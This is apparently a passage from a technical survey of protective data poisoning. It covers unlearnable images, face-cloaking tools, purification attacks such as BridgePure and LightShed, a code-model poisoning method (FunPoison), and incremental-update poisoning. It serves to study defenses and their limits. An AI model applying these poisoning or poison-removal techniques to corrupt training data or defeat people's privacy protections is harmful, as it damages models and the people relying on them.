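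A trainer who knows which releases are clean can always go back to them, so the clean-only run gives the lowest accuracy the trainer has to accept. It may be easy to find out which releases are clean. If a platform announces in March that it has begun to protect its pictures, everything the trainer copied before March is clean. The trainer may even have kept the model it trained in February.

A small amount of clean data may also be enough to repair a poisoned model. In their work on provable bounds, Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on data containing error-minimising noise and continued training it on clean CIFAR-10 images, keeping its parameters close to their previous values. With 5–10% of the training set, or 2,500–5,000 images, accuracy rose from around 10% to nearly 80%. One clean release in the example would supply that many images.

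### Mixtures in which poison adds little

Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise, bounded by 8/255, to a random subset of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained one ResNet-18 on the noisy and clean images together and another on the remaining clean images alone. They measured the accuracy of both models on clean test images.

| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures only | With sample-wise poison added | With class-wise poison added |
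|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 94.95% | – | – |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 0 | 50,000 | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

The table keeps the total at 50,000 pictures, so adding poison means removing clean pictures, and the values in the clean-only column fall too. In a staged release, the number of clean pictures stays the same after poisoning begins, so the table doesn't show how accuracy changes for a trainer whose collection gradually fills with poison.

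The combination of 10,000 clean and 40,000 poisoned pictures matches the worked example after ten releases. On these figures, the trainer scores 84.30% after the second release and about 87% after the tenth. The eight poisoned releases do not lower its accuracy, but ten clean releases would have raised it to 94.95%. With sample-wise noise, the trainer gains 2.55 of a possible 10.65 percentage points, so the poison prevents about three quarters of the improvement.

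All eight mixtures in the table scored slightly higher than their clean parts alone. Any one of these differences could be chance, but together they suggest that the model learns a little from the poisoned pictures. The poisoning therefore falls somewhat short of full denial, and there is no sign that adding the poisoned pictures lowers accuracy.

The clean-only column also shows how much the publisher loses by starting to poison late. With two more clean releases, the trainer's accuracy floor would rise to 89.77%, and with four more, to 92.56%. Either increase is larger than the effect of adding 40,000 poisoned pictures to 10,000 clean ones.

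The table has no mixtures between 80% and 100% poisoned, the range the example stays in after release ten. Accuracy falls below 20% when no clean pictures remain, which never happens to a trainer who keeps a clean stock. In the example, accuracy would probably stay near the floor set by the clean pictures, because error-minimising noise leaves the poisoned pictures with almost no loss and the model learns mostly from the clean ones. But at 95%, only one picture in twenty is clean, and the table does not show whether training still works as well at that level.

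In the adversarial-examples paper, Fowl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with stronger poison. They altered each picture so that a model trained on clean data would misclassify it, but left its label correct. A ResNet-18 trained only on these pictures scored 6.25% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to the alterations containing features of the wrong class, so that training on them resembles training on mislabelled data. But they report that models trained on partly poisoned data did only as well as they would have if the trainer had removed the poisoned pictures. They also discuss the case of someone who scraped data before the poisoning began.

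### When the clean stock lacks a class

Even when only a small share of the whole dataset is poisoned, one class can be entirely poisoned. Huang and colleagues poisoned only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10. With class-wise noise, the model misclassified almost all clean test pictures of birds but did about as well as usual on the other nine classes.

Their face-recognition result is more extreme, with 16% accuracy on the 50 protected people. Those people made up less than 0.5% of the 10,575 in the training set, and the model recognised the others in 86% of their clean photos. Fowl and colleagues used their adversarial poison in the same setting and got 8% accuracy on the protected people. The photos of the other 10,525 people didn't help the trainer, because none of them showed what the protected 50 looked like.

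The cumulative fraction is therefore more informative when calculated separately for each class. If someone joins the platform after it starts poisoning photos, her fraction is 100% until the trainer finds a clean picture of her elsewhere. The worked example applies to someone who already has years of unprotected photos.

Huang and colleagues found that this kind of protection was limited against *face verification*, where the system only has to decide whether two photos show the same person. The system had learned from the clean faces which features distinguish people in general, so it still performed well on the 50 protected people, although less well than on the others. Verification accuracy fell to near chance only when the whole training set was poisoned.

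### Mixtures in which poison does harm

Two more recent papers report that poisoned images can push a model's accuracy below its floor. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the *Bayes error*, the error rate that even the best possible classifier can't avoid because some inputs fit more than one label. They estimate it from how similar each picture's features are to those of other classes, then adjust the pictures, within a bound of 8/255, to maximize the estimate, so that classes that were well separated start to overlap.

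Their main test divided CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 pictures. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise gave 92.51%, which supports Huang and colleagues' finding that such pictures help slightly. Adding it with the new perturbations gave 69.68%, which is 21 points below the correct baseline of the clean half alone and therefore counts as harm under the strict definition. If each release in the example contained 12,500 pictures, the first figure would be the trainer's accuracy after release two, and the other two would be the possible accuracies after release four.

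When the whole training set was poisoned, accuracy was 28.12% with the new method and 20.50% with error-minimising noise. The new method therefore looks weaker in the usual test, but it does far more damage when poisoned data is mixed with clean data. A publisher whose trainer already has clean data can't choose a method from the full-poisoning results, which most papers emphasise.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, their procedure cannot lower the estimated Bayes error of the training data, even if some pictures have to stay unaltered. The word "provably" in the title covers only this result. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. But the estimate describes the altered pictures, while the trainer's model has to classify unaltered ones, whose Bayes error the publisher can't influence. The loss of accuracy on clean pictures is therefore an experimental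 result that the theorem does not guarantee.

Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, also try to make poison work in mixtures. They point out that older methods have conflicting objectives, because the trainer minimises its loss on clean pictures while the publisher tries to maximise the loss on pictures of the same kind. Their publisher instead trains a deliberately bad model on its own pictures with random wrong labels and some clean pictures with correct labels. It then alters its own pictures, keeping their correct labels, so that training on the mixture produces nearly the same parameters as the bad model has.

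With 10,000 clean and 40,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the trainer's model scored 57.8% when the publisher knew which clean pictures the trainer had. It scored 60.2% at the same poisoned share when the publisher had to substitute other clean pictures. Yu and Sakuma compare the results at every poisoned share with the same clean accuracy of about 94%, which apparently comes from training on the full clean dataset. Part of the 36-point gap between 94% and 57.8% is therefore due to the trainer having fewer clean pictures. Huang and colleagues report 84.30% for 10,000 clean pictures, which is a better baseline, although they used a different training recipe. The 57.8% result is still about 26 points below it.

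Yu and Sakuma obtained this result with perturbations of up to 25/255, about three times the usual bound of 8/255. At 8/255, the model kept 90.9% accuracy even when 80% of the data was poisoned. They conclude that poisoning only part of a dataset requires larger perturbations, which is hard to reconcile with the 21-point loss in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report at 8/255. Both results could be right because the methods differ, but Zhang and colleagues' result needs independent replication before a publisher relies on it.

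Accuracy also falls as the share of poisoned data rises. At 25/255, it was 88.4% with 20% poison and 72.0% with 40%, and Yu and Sakuma treat 40% as the minimum for a useful effect. In the worked example, the poisoned share passes 40% at the fourth release. If the trainer had already collected twenty clean releases, the share would not pass 40% until the fourteenth poisoned release.

### Harm is easier to notice than denial

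If a model's accuracy falls from 84% to 58% after a few releases, the trainer will see the drop on any trustworthy test set. Under denial, accuracy instead levels off, which also happens with clean data as a collection grows.

Yu and Sakuma tested whether a suspicious trainer could find a poisoned data source by training a separate model on each source and comparing the models' accuracies. This identified the poisoned source every time, because a model trained only on poisoned pictures has very low accuracy. The same check could work with one model per release if the releases are large enough to train on. A publisher could try to evade the check by leaving part of each release clean, but that would give the trainer more clean data.

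Once the trainer finds the poisoned releases, it can drop them and return to its accuracy floor. Yu and Sakuma reply that the publisher still benefits, because the trainer has used extra computation and can't use the data. That is true, but the publisher could also have denied the trainer use of the data with ordinary error-minimising noise, which changes the data less visibly. The harm lasts only while the trainer fails to notice it or can't tell which releases are responsible.

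### Ten per cent poison in a code dataset

All the image results require poisoning a large part of the collection. For program code, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Train in Vain* that poisoning only 10% is enough for protection. Their method, FunPoison, inserts short pieces of code that compile and run but don't change what the program does. An earlier method, CoProtector, had a clear effect only when it poisoned the whole dataset, and most of its changes stopped the code from compiling.

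The trainer *fine-tunes* a pretrained language model, which means it continues training the model on new data. If it starts from the same pretrained model at each step and uses all the code collected so far, the reasoning about order and frequency still applies. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 100,000 Java functions and measured the share of 164 programming tasks it solved at the first attempt. The pretrained model solved 31%, the model fine-tuned on clean data solved 38%, and the model fine-tuned on data with 10% poison solved 20%.

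Xiao and colleagues count the defence as successful if fine-tuning brings no meaningful gain over the pretrained model. This baseline shows whether fine-tuning was worthwhile, but isolating the effect of the poisoned functions would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the 90,000 clean functions alone. In a control experiment that put the same fragments into branches of the program that never run, 10% poison left the result at 38%. The clean 90% alone would probably give about the same, in which case the harm is roughly 18 points, or 30 tasks. Results for other models also suggest harm. CodeLlama-7B, for example, solved 23% of the tasks after poisoned fine-tuning and 31% after clean fine-tuning.

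Such a small share may be enough because a code model learns to write what it has seen, including the useless fragments, whereas an image classifier can learn to rely on noise and still classify a clean picture by its content. Xiao and colleagues found that 415 of the 435 occurrences of one kind of fragment in the model's output were in programs that failed their tests. But about 80% of all its programs failed, so this correlation is weaker than it looks, and the control experiment is better evidence.

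If the result holds for staged releases, the publisher has a much greater advantage than with images. If a trainer had collected eighteen clean releases, two fully poisoned ones would bring the poisoned share of its data to 10%. Only 80.3% of the Java functions had a safe place to insert a fragment, so reaching 10% would take a third poisoned release. The trainer would still have the model it fine-tuned on the eighteen clean releases, and could keep using it if it tests each new model against the last.

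## Whether poisoned releases still protect once the trainer adapts

The mixture experiments assume that the trainer uses a standard model and training method, however bad the results. A trainer with a disappointing model would probably try other methods, and it can apply each one to every release it has stored. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that, for this reason, protective poisoning against face recognition will eventually fail, no matter how well it works at first. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular tool, so it may apply to other kinds of data too, but some of its premises hold much better for faces than for news photos, for example.

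### The repeated game

In each round of their game, the publisher perturbs new pictures and releases them. The trainer adds them to its collection and trains a model on any part of it, using any method. The publisher wins the round if the perturbations were small and the model misclassifies unaltered pictures. Both sides can change their methods between rounds. The pictures can change too, because new people join and faces age.

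Let $a_j$ be the method the publisher used to perturb release $j$. Suppose that before round $i$ the trainer discovers a training method that works despite $a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}$. The trainer can then use those releases alone and ignore later ones until it finds a method that works on them too. Nothing the publisher does from round $i$ onwards can damage a model trained only on the earlier releases. So $a_j$ has to defeat every method the trainer tries while release $j$ is still useful, but the trainer needs only one method that works on enough old pictures.

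The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The publisher cannot change a perturbation after the trainer has copied the picture.
2. Old pictures remain useful to the trainer.
3. The trainer eventually finds a method that resists the perturbations in its old pictures.
4. The trainer can tell that the method works.

The first is true almost by definition. For the second, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained on pictures of people at age 20 could reliably recognise them at 30. The third is a prediction, and most of their experiments bear on it, while they take the fourth for granted.

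The trainer has the advantage of moving last. If people instead change their appearance in front of the camera, they have the advantage, because they can adapt to a model the trainer has already committed to.

### What Fawkes and LowKey do

A large face-recognition system usually identifies people by comparing pictures, not by learning a separate category for each person. It passes every collected picture through a *feature extractor*, a pretrained network that turns a face into a list of numbers, and stores the numbers with the person's name. To identify a new photo, it finds the stored picture with the closest numbers and returns the name stored with it. Retraining can be as simple as running the whole collection through a better extractor.

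Fawkes, an academic program from July 2020, and LowKey, a web application from January 2021, let users perturb their photos before posting them. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Both tools move the numbers an extractor computes for a user's posted photos away from those of her real face, so that a later clean photo of her is closer to somebody else's. The designers don't know which extractor the trainer uses, so they use known extractors as surrogates when crafting the perturbations.

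Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each celebrity, 70% of the pictures stood in for photos posted online and the other 30% for clean photos taken later. In each run, one celebrity was the protected user, with every online picture perturbed at the tool's strongest setting, while the other 529 celebrities' pictures were unaltered. The researchers averaged the results over 20 protected celebrities. The tools worked against a trainer that did not adapt to them. A system built on an older extractor called WebFace misidentified the protected users in 55–77% of their clean photos, depending on the tool and version, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

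### A trainer that studies the tool

Anyone, including the trainer, can download Fawkes or use LowKey's website. In the next experiment, the trainer ran the tools on pictures of up to 265 other celebrities and fine-tuned WebFace to assign the same name to a person's clean and perturbed pictures. The trainer didn't need to know how the tools worked. After the fine-tuning, the error for protected users was no higher than for the average user, whichever tool they used. The fine-tuning also worked against the tools for people outside the fine-tuning set and on PubFig, a second collection of 150 celebrities.

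The trainer's task is easier than ordinary *adversarial training*, in which a model has to resist perturbations designed against it. The perturbations in released data are already fixed, so the trainer only has to train a model that works despite them.

The trainer can also train a detector to spot perturbed pictures. One small network was fine-tuned on clean and perturbed pictures of 25 people. On pictures of 20 other people, it caught 99.8% of the perturbed pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed. A detector trained on Fawkes pictures also caught nearly all LowKey pictures, but one trained on LowKey pictures caught only 44% of Fawkes pictures.

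The precision figure comes from a test with equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures. If only one picture in a thousand were perturbed, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct detection. The trainer would lose only 0.2% of its clean pictures. The false alarms would matter more to the people in those pictures if the police used such a detector to single out anyone who had tried to avoid recognition, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fear.

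The clean-data floor also applies to each person. Filtering is useful when a person also has clean pictures online, and very few are needed. In the same study, a single clean picture among a user's perturbed ones was enough to defeat the protection. The system identifies a person by the closest stored picture, so one clean picture can be enough no matter how many perturbed ones there are. Collaborative poisoning, which earlier researchers had proposed to make up for such leaks, can't help people whose clean pictures are already in the collection, because a trainer can match new photos against pictures posted before the first poisoning tools came out.

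### A trainer that waits

A trainer unaware of these tools may still defeat them by adopting a newer extractor. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran each tool's pictures through several extractors whose developers had not prepared them for poison. Fawkes 1.0, the April 2021 version, used the Celeb1M extractor as its surrogate, while the original 0.3 had used WebFace.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | LowKey | Fawkes 1.0 |
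|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects | Protects (100% error) |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Protects | Fails |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | Fails | Mostly fails (16% error) | Fails |

CLIP is a general image-and-text model that OpenAI released in January 2021. Without fine-tuning, it identified 83% of clean faces and had a 29% error rate on people protected by LowKey. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces raised its accuracy but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The version in the table is a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned parameters. It identified 92% of clean faces. LowKey roughly doubled its error rate, from 8% to 16%, but the system still recognised protected people 84% of the time.

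The release dates are weaker evidence for the waiting argument than they first appear. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes 0.3 failed even against extractors older than it. These results show that a tool often fails against models its designers didn't target, whether or not those models are newer than the tool.

A separate test on ImageNet better isolates the effect of time. The researchers perturbed test pictures by up to 16/255 to fool four models from 2015, then showed them to later models. A ResNet-101 from December 2015 got only 8% right, compared with 76% of clean pictures. The best model from 2018 got 49% right, and one from October 2020 got 57%. Progress was uneven, with one 2019 model getting only 26%, and even the 2020 model lost 26 points to perturbations designed for 2015 models. The trend favours the trainer, but the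 test attacked finished models and involved no poisoned training data, and it doesn't show how long a trainer would have to wait.

A more basic reason to expect the third premise to hold is that a protected photo has to remain recognisable to people, so it still contains the information that identifies the person. A model that used the same features people use would not be misled. The publisher relies on the gap between human and machine vision, which newer models tend to narrow. This reasoning is weaker for data whose value lies in detail that people can't see, such as faint textures in medical scans, because a perturbation might destroy that detail without anyone noticing.

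One of the face experiments resembles a staged release. Half of each protected user's pictures carried Fawkes 0.3 perturbations, as if the user had posted them before upgrading, and the other half carried Fawkes 1.0 perturbations. The Celeb1M extractor had a 100% error rate when all the pictures carried the newer perturbations, but 6% with this mix. The older perturbations had essentially no effect on that extractor, so upgrading the tool did little for people who had already posted pictures with the old version.

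A trainer can recognise a few protected people without giving up accuracy on everyone else by combining two extractors. MagFace alone identifies 96.6% of clean faces, so the system can run it first and use the more resistant extractor only when MagFace finds no close match. With the confidence threshold set so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed the second check, the combined system matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy on clean pictures and kept most of the resistance. Users could respond by making their perturbed pictures resemble another particular person, so that MagFace matches them to that person with high confidence. The trainer could then check whether the matching picture is perturbed and, if so, use the second extractor anyway.

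### Pretrained models learn from older poison

Face recognition has relied on pretrained extractors for years, while most research on unlearnable images has trained models from random parameters. *When Priors Backfire*, from March 2026, compares the two starting points on CIFAR-10. The first column below is for a ResNet-18 that started from random parameters, and the second is for one pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the protected images.

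| Protection | From random parameters | From a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game Unlearnable Example | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Without labelled examples of the ten classes, a pretrained model would score no better than chance, so accuracy of 62% or 83% means it learned from the protected pictures. The first two methods no longer deny it the use of those pictures, while the third still mostly does.

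The researchers' explanation is that a pretrained model can already represent ships, so the noise is no longer easier to learn than the picture's content, as it usually is. In support of this, they found that accuracy on poisoned data fell as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

Pretraining helps the trainer less when the pretraining pictures are unrelated to the poisoned ones. On photos of house numbers, the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 reached 38% accuracy with error-minimising noise, against 91% on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise, pretraining on house numbers gave 28%, while pretraining on CIFAR-100, a set of similar everyday objects, gave 49%. A publisher of unusual pictures may therefore stay protected longer than a publisher of holiday photos, until someone pretrains a model on similar material.

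BAIT, in the last row of the table, is the same researchers' countermeasure for publishers. It gives each class a noise pattern and trains a pretrained surrogate to label the noisy pictures correctly. It then adjusts the patterns so that adding the "dog" pattern to a picture of a ship makes the surrogate label it "dog". The noise has to override content that the model already recognizes. With the noise limited to 8/255, BAIT kept the accuracy of four pretrained networks between 14% and 22% on CIFAR-10, and it remained effective against models pretrained on other datasets.

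This is an improvement, but heavy JPEG compression undoes most of it. At the strongest setting tested, the model reached 68% accuracy with BAIT's pictures, compared with 74% with clean pictures compressed in the same way. The researchers point out that such compression visibly damages the pictures, though a trainer interested only in accuracy might not mind. BAIT also uses one averaged pattern per class, a design that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues criticised because a trainer can estimate the pattern by averaging. And BAIT protects only future releases, so a publisher that used error-minimising noise in 2021 can't apply it to the copies a trainer took then.

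### Removing the poison

A trainer can try to remove the poison from the pictures instead of training a model that resists it, which researchers call *purification*. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) considered a trainer that has a few unprotected pictures and access to the protection tool. The trainer runs the tool on these pictures to get matched pairs of clean and protected versions. It then trains a model on the pairs to turn protected pictures back into clean ones, and applies that model to everything it has collected. The researchers call the exposure of such pairs "protection leakage".

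The comparison also covers two approaches that need no clean pictures. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on small patterns. D-VAE learns to separate the perturbation from the picture using only protected pictures. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the treated data. A model trained on clean data scored 94.01%.

| Protection | Untreated | Adversarial training | D-VAE | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
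|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 23.79% | 83.86% | 88.75% | 93.64% | 93.87% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.52% | 81.78% | 90.22% | 93.86% | 93.56% |
| Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison | 9.51% | 81.82% | 83.22% | 86.81% | 92.91% |

With 500 pairs, the trainer can almost entirely remove two of the three protections. On photos of 100 people, the same number of pairs raised accuracy from 2–3% to between 82% and 88%, compared with 88% on clean photos. The BridgePure figures are the best of several settings for each protection, so they apply to a capable trainer with some way of choosing between settings. Such a trainer could set aside some of its clean pictures to do this.

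A small stock of clean pictures can help a trainer more as matched pairs than as extra training data. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found that 500 matched pairs restored more accuracy than adding 4,000 unprotected pictures to the training set. A publisher that releases two clean batches of 5,000 before it starts poisoning gives the trainer more than enough pictures to make that many pairs. Keeping the poisoning tool private may not stop the trainer from getting them. If a platform alters every photo its users upload, a trainer can open an account, upload its own photos and download the altered versions.

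Purification also affects how accuracy changes over a sequence of releases. Suppose the trainer holds 10,000 clean and 40,000 poisoned pictures and has gained almost nothing from the last eight releases. Once it has a working purifier, all 40,000 become usable at the next retraining. Accuracy then jumps to roughly what ten clean releases would have given, and the publisher loses the protection on all eight releases at once.

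Tools that protect artists' work have run into the same problem. Glaze perturbs artworks so that image generators can't pick up an artist's style, and NightShade makes generators link the artist's work to unrelated concepts. The University of Cambridge put their combined downloads at almost nine million in June 2025. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used the tools to make its own protected examples and trained a network on them to recognise and remove the perturbations. The network detected 99.98% of images protected with NightShade and flagged no clean ones.

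LightShed estimates the perturbation in a picture and subtracts it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) takes LightShed's success as evidence that current protections use only a small, regular part of the space of possible perturbations, and explores less regular ones as a remedy. Less regular noise would make many unlearnable pictures less effective, because much of their noise works by having a pattern that a network learns quickly. Such a pattern is probably also easy for another network to find and remove. The adversarial poison in the table fits this idea, because it consists of misleading features rather than a simple pattern, and BridgePure needed eight times as many pairs to undo it.

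Some trainers may not need examples of the poison. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image-editing models with a short written instruction to remove noise. This worked in eight case studies covering six protection schemes, and it outperformed the specialised removal methods they compared it with. Larger and newer editing models did better, as expected from the waiting argument. Some of the schemes guard against deepfakes or style copying and others add watermarks, so the result applies to unlearnable training pictures only by analogy.

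Pleimling and colleagues also designed perturbations for two protection schemes to resist their own denoiser, but the denoiser still removed them. They recommend more work on perturbations in the *low-frequency* part of a picture, meaning its broad shapes and gradual changes of colour. A watermark of this kind showed promise against denoising, but a barely noticeable crop destroyed it.

### When old pictures aren't enough

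The trainer's safest strategy, keeping the old releases and ignoring the new ones, assumes that the old pictures still do the job. The value of a picture may fall over time. Let $h$ be the time in which it loses half its value to the trainer, and $D$ the delay between its release and the trainer's discovery of a method that resists its perturbation. If the value falls at a steady rate, the trainer eventually gets the fraction

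$$2^{-D/h}$$

of it. Eight months passed between the release of Fawkes and that of MagFace. With a delay that long, a trainer gets about 95% of the value of face pictures that take ten years to lose half their value. For pictures of fashion products with a half-life of six months, it gets 40%, and for news photos with a half-life of one month less than 1%. The half-lives are only illustrations, but they show why an argument that is convincing for faces may fail for a news agency.

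A trainer that needs fresh data has to overcome each new protection method, so the publisher can stay ahead by changing methods faster than the trainer can respond. This requires methods that the trainer can't study in advance. If the protection tool is public, the trainer is delayed only by the time it takes to generate examples with it and fine-tune a model.

New users create a similar gap even when faces barely age. A person who joins the platform in release 20 doesn't appear in the first 19, so the trainer can't recognise her by ignoring later releases. It has to overcome the protection on release 20 or a later one, or find a clean picture of her elsewhere. If the number of users grows by 5% a month and the trainer is always six months behind, about a quarter of users joined in that time and are still protected. The trainer eventually catches up with each of them, but the publisher keeps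 protecting newer users.

Changing methods often keeps the publisher ahead of the trainer, but data with several kinds of noise can be easier to learn from than data with one kind, as Huang and colleagues found when they mixed two sets of patterns. When a person stays on the platform for years, each change also adds another kind of noise to the trainer's collection of their data, and the trainer may need to overcome only one kind.

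### A trainer that cannot check its results

The fourth premise, that the trainer can tell when a method works, is easy to satisfy if the trainer has clean test pictures. An adaptive trainer can create its own test by running the public tool on clean photos it has of people.

A trainer whose pictures all come from the publisher is in a harder position, because any it sets aside for testing carry the same poison as the rest. A model that has learned the noise can do well on such a test and fail on clean pictures. It might even score higher on the test than a model that has learned the real content. D-VAE or adversarial training could still help, but the trainer would have no reliable way to tell whether they had worked or to choose their settings.

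A trainer needs only a few clean pictures to detect a large effect. On 20 labelled photos, a face recogniser with an 8% error rate makes one or two mistakes on average, while one with a 55% error rate makes eleven. Telling 84% accuracy from 87% would take more than a thousand photos. Most trainers can photograph a few dozen faces or dogs themselves, and the finished model's customers also submit clean pictures and complain about wrong answers.

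The exception is data that only the publisher can produce, such as images from its own satellites or of specimens that nobody else has. If the publisher has poisoned every release from the start and never runs the poisoning tool on anyone else's images, the trainer has neither clean test data nor matched clean and poisoned versions of the same image. This is probably the best case for protective poisoning. The trainer can still wait for a pretrained model that handles such images, but it may have to sell the resulting product before it finds out whether the model works.

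### Secret randomness and replaced files

To adapt, a trainer must be able to make more of the poison it wants to resist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might prevent this by using secret random settings for each user, so that learning to resist one user's perturbations would not help with another's. Fawkes and LowKey don't do this, and the researchers consider designing such a tool an open problem. BridgePure succeeded against autoregressive noise, which has random weights, but this doesn't show whether secret settings for each user would work, because its training pairs came from the same protection mechanism as the pictures it had to clean.

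Secret settings suit face recognition, where each user is a separate class and can have a separate pattern. In a collection with ten classes and thousands of contributors, giving each contributor a different pattern would put many patterns in every class and might weaken the protection. Secrecy also would not stop a trainer who waits for a better model or uses a general-purpose denoiser, because neither approach requires examples of the poison.

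The dash-cam company in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* instead keeps secret a key that lets approved users remove the poison, and it can change this key every month. If an approved user leaks one key, that month's footage is permanently exposed, but the key doesn't work on other months. The leak also gives a trainer matched copies of the footage with and without the poison. If the company makes its poison in a similar way every month, those pairs may help the trainer clean the rest.

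A publisher might also try to get around the first premise by replacing old files on its site with better-protected versions. This works against a trainer that arrives later, or one that stores only links and downloads the pictures again for each retraining. It can backfire against a trainer that kept copies. If the old file was unprotected, that trainer now has a matched pair of clean and protected versions without needing the protection tool. Replacing an archive of 5,000 clean photos would supply 5,000 pairs, ten times the 500 that BridgePure used to undo most of the protection on CIFAR-10.

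Replacing one protected version with another also gives something away. Let the two versions be $x+\delta_1$ and $x+\delta_2$. Subtracting one from the other removes the picture and leaves $\delta_1-\delta_2$, which shows the trainer what the perturbations look like. Averaging them gives

$$x + \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}$$

If a trainer averages two versions of a file whose perturbations are unrelated and equally strong, the remaining perturbation is typically about 71% as strong as either one. With $k$ such versions, it is typically $1/\sqrt{k}$ as strong. A publisher that replaces files should therefore start from its existing protected version or leave the files alone.

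### What the publisher can still gain

The survey by Li and colleagues describes research on unlearnable data as a cat-and-mouse contest that keeps producing new methods, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that an arms race is possible. The survey is right about unreleased pictures, since researchers can always invent a better perturbation for them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are right about pictures that a trainer has already copied, because those keep the perturbation they had when they were copied.

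Poisoning can still help a publisher with modest aims. It may deter a competitor that could get similar pictures elsewhere, because removing the poison takes effort and the competitor may not know whether it has succeeded. It may also delay a trainer until the data have lost most of their value. Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services verify who owns a picture before altering it. This would especially help artists, because a purifier for one artist's paintings needs clean paintings by the same artist. However, five or ten clean paintings were enough in their tests with Glaze and another tool, Mist.

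Delay helps much less if someone wants to stay unrecognisable for decades. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that these people need laws restricting face recognition. They also warn that poisoning tools can leave users worse off, because some would never have posted their photos without the promised protection, and the trainer will still have those photos when it fails.

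## How accuracy changes when a model is updated one batch at a time

When a model is updated incrementally, each release partly overwrites the effects of earlier ones, so the order of the releases matters and the cumulative poison fraction no longer determines accuracy. A poisoner who can see or estimate the current model can also tailor each batch to it. This tailoring would achieve little against a trainer who starts a new model each time.

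### A model with one parameter

The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. A model has a single parameter $\theta$, which estimates the mean of some quantity. After each release, the trainer moves it a fifth of the way towards the mean $m_t$ of the new batch:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + 0.2\,(m_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Suppose each update moves a parameter a fifth of the way toward the mean of the newest batch. Clean batches have a mean of 0, and the poisoner shifts its batches by 1. The parameter is at 0 after five clean releases. After another $k$ releases, all poisoned, it is at $1-0.8^k$, which is 0.67 for $k=5$. Each later clean release removes a fifth of the remaining shift, so five of them leave $0.67 \times 0.8^5 = 0.22$. A trainer who retrains from scratch on the same 15 releases gets the plain average of all the batches, which is 0.33.

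| Releases after the first five clean ones | Incremental updating | Average of all batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 poisoned | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5 poisoned | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 poisoned, then 1 clean | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 5 poisoned, then 5 clean | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 5 poisoned, then 10 clean | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The updated model moves further under attack than the plain average does, and it recovers faster afterwards. The plain average weights all releases equally, while the updated model gives a batch that arrived $j$ releases ago a weight of $0.2 \times 0.8^j$, so the batch's influence halves about every three releases.

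Old clean data also protect the updated model much less than they protect the average. Fourteen poisoned releases move the updated model 95% of the way to the poisoner's value, however many clean releases came before. The average needs 95 poisoned releases to move that far after only five clean ones. If the poisoner controls a share $p$ of each batch, the updated model settles a fraction $p$ of the way to the poisoner's value, so its accuracy depends mainly on the poisoned share of recent releases.

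The size of a release affects the model only by changing how much training is done. In the example, a release of 500 pictures moves the model as far as one of 5,000, because the trainer takes one step per release. Real trainers usually take more steps on a larger release. Suppose each mini-batch of 50 pictures moves the parameter 2% of the remaining distance to its target. A poisoned release of 2,500 pictures then moves it 64% of the way, and one of 5,000 moves it 87%. Two releases of 2,500 in a row also move it 87%, so dividing the same poison into smaller releases makes no difference unless the trainer adjusts its training to the size of the release.

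The quick recovery is the least realistic part of the example. A neural network has many parameters, and training on clean data corrects only those that affect its output on that data. If later releases contain no ships, they may not restore the model's ability to recognise ships.

### Poisoning as a control problem

A poisoner who sees the parameter at 0 could move it to 0.67 with a single release, but this requires shifting that batch by 3.36 instead of 1. If the effort grows with the square of the shift, the single jump takes 11.3 units of effort, while five releases shifted by 1 each take 5 in total. The jump gets the model there four releases earlier, and keeping it there takes only 0.45 per release. Weighing such schedules is a control problem.

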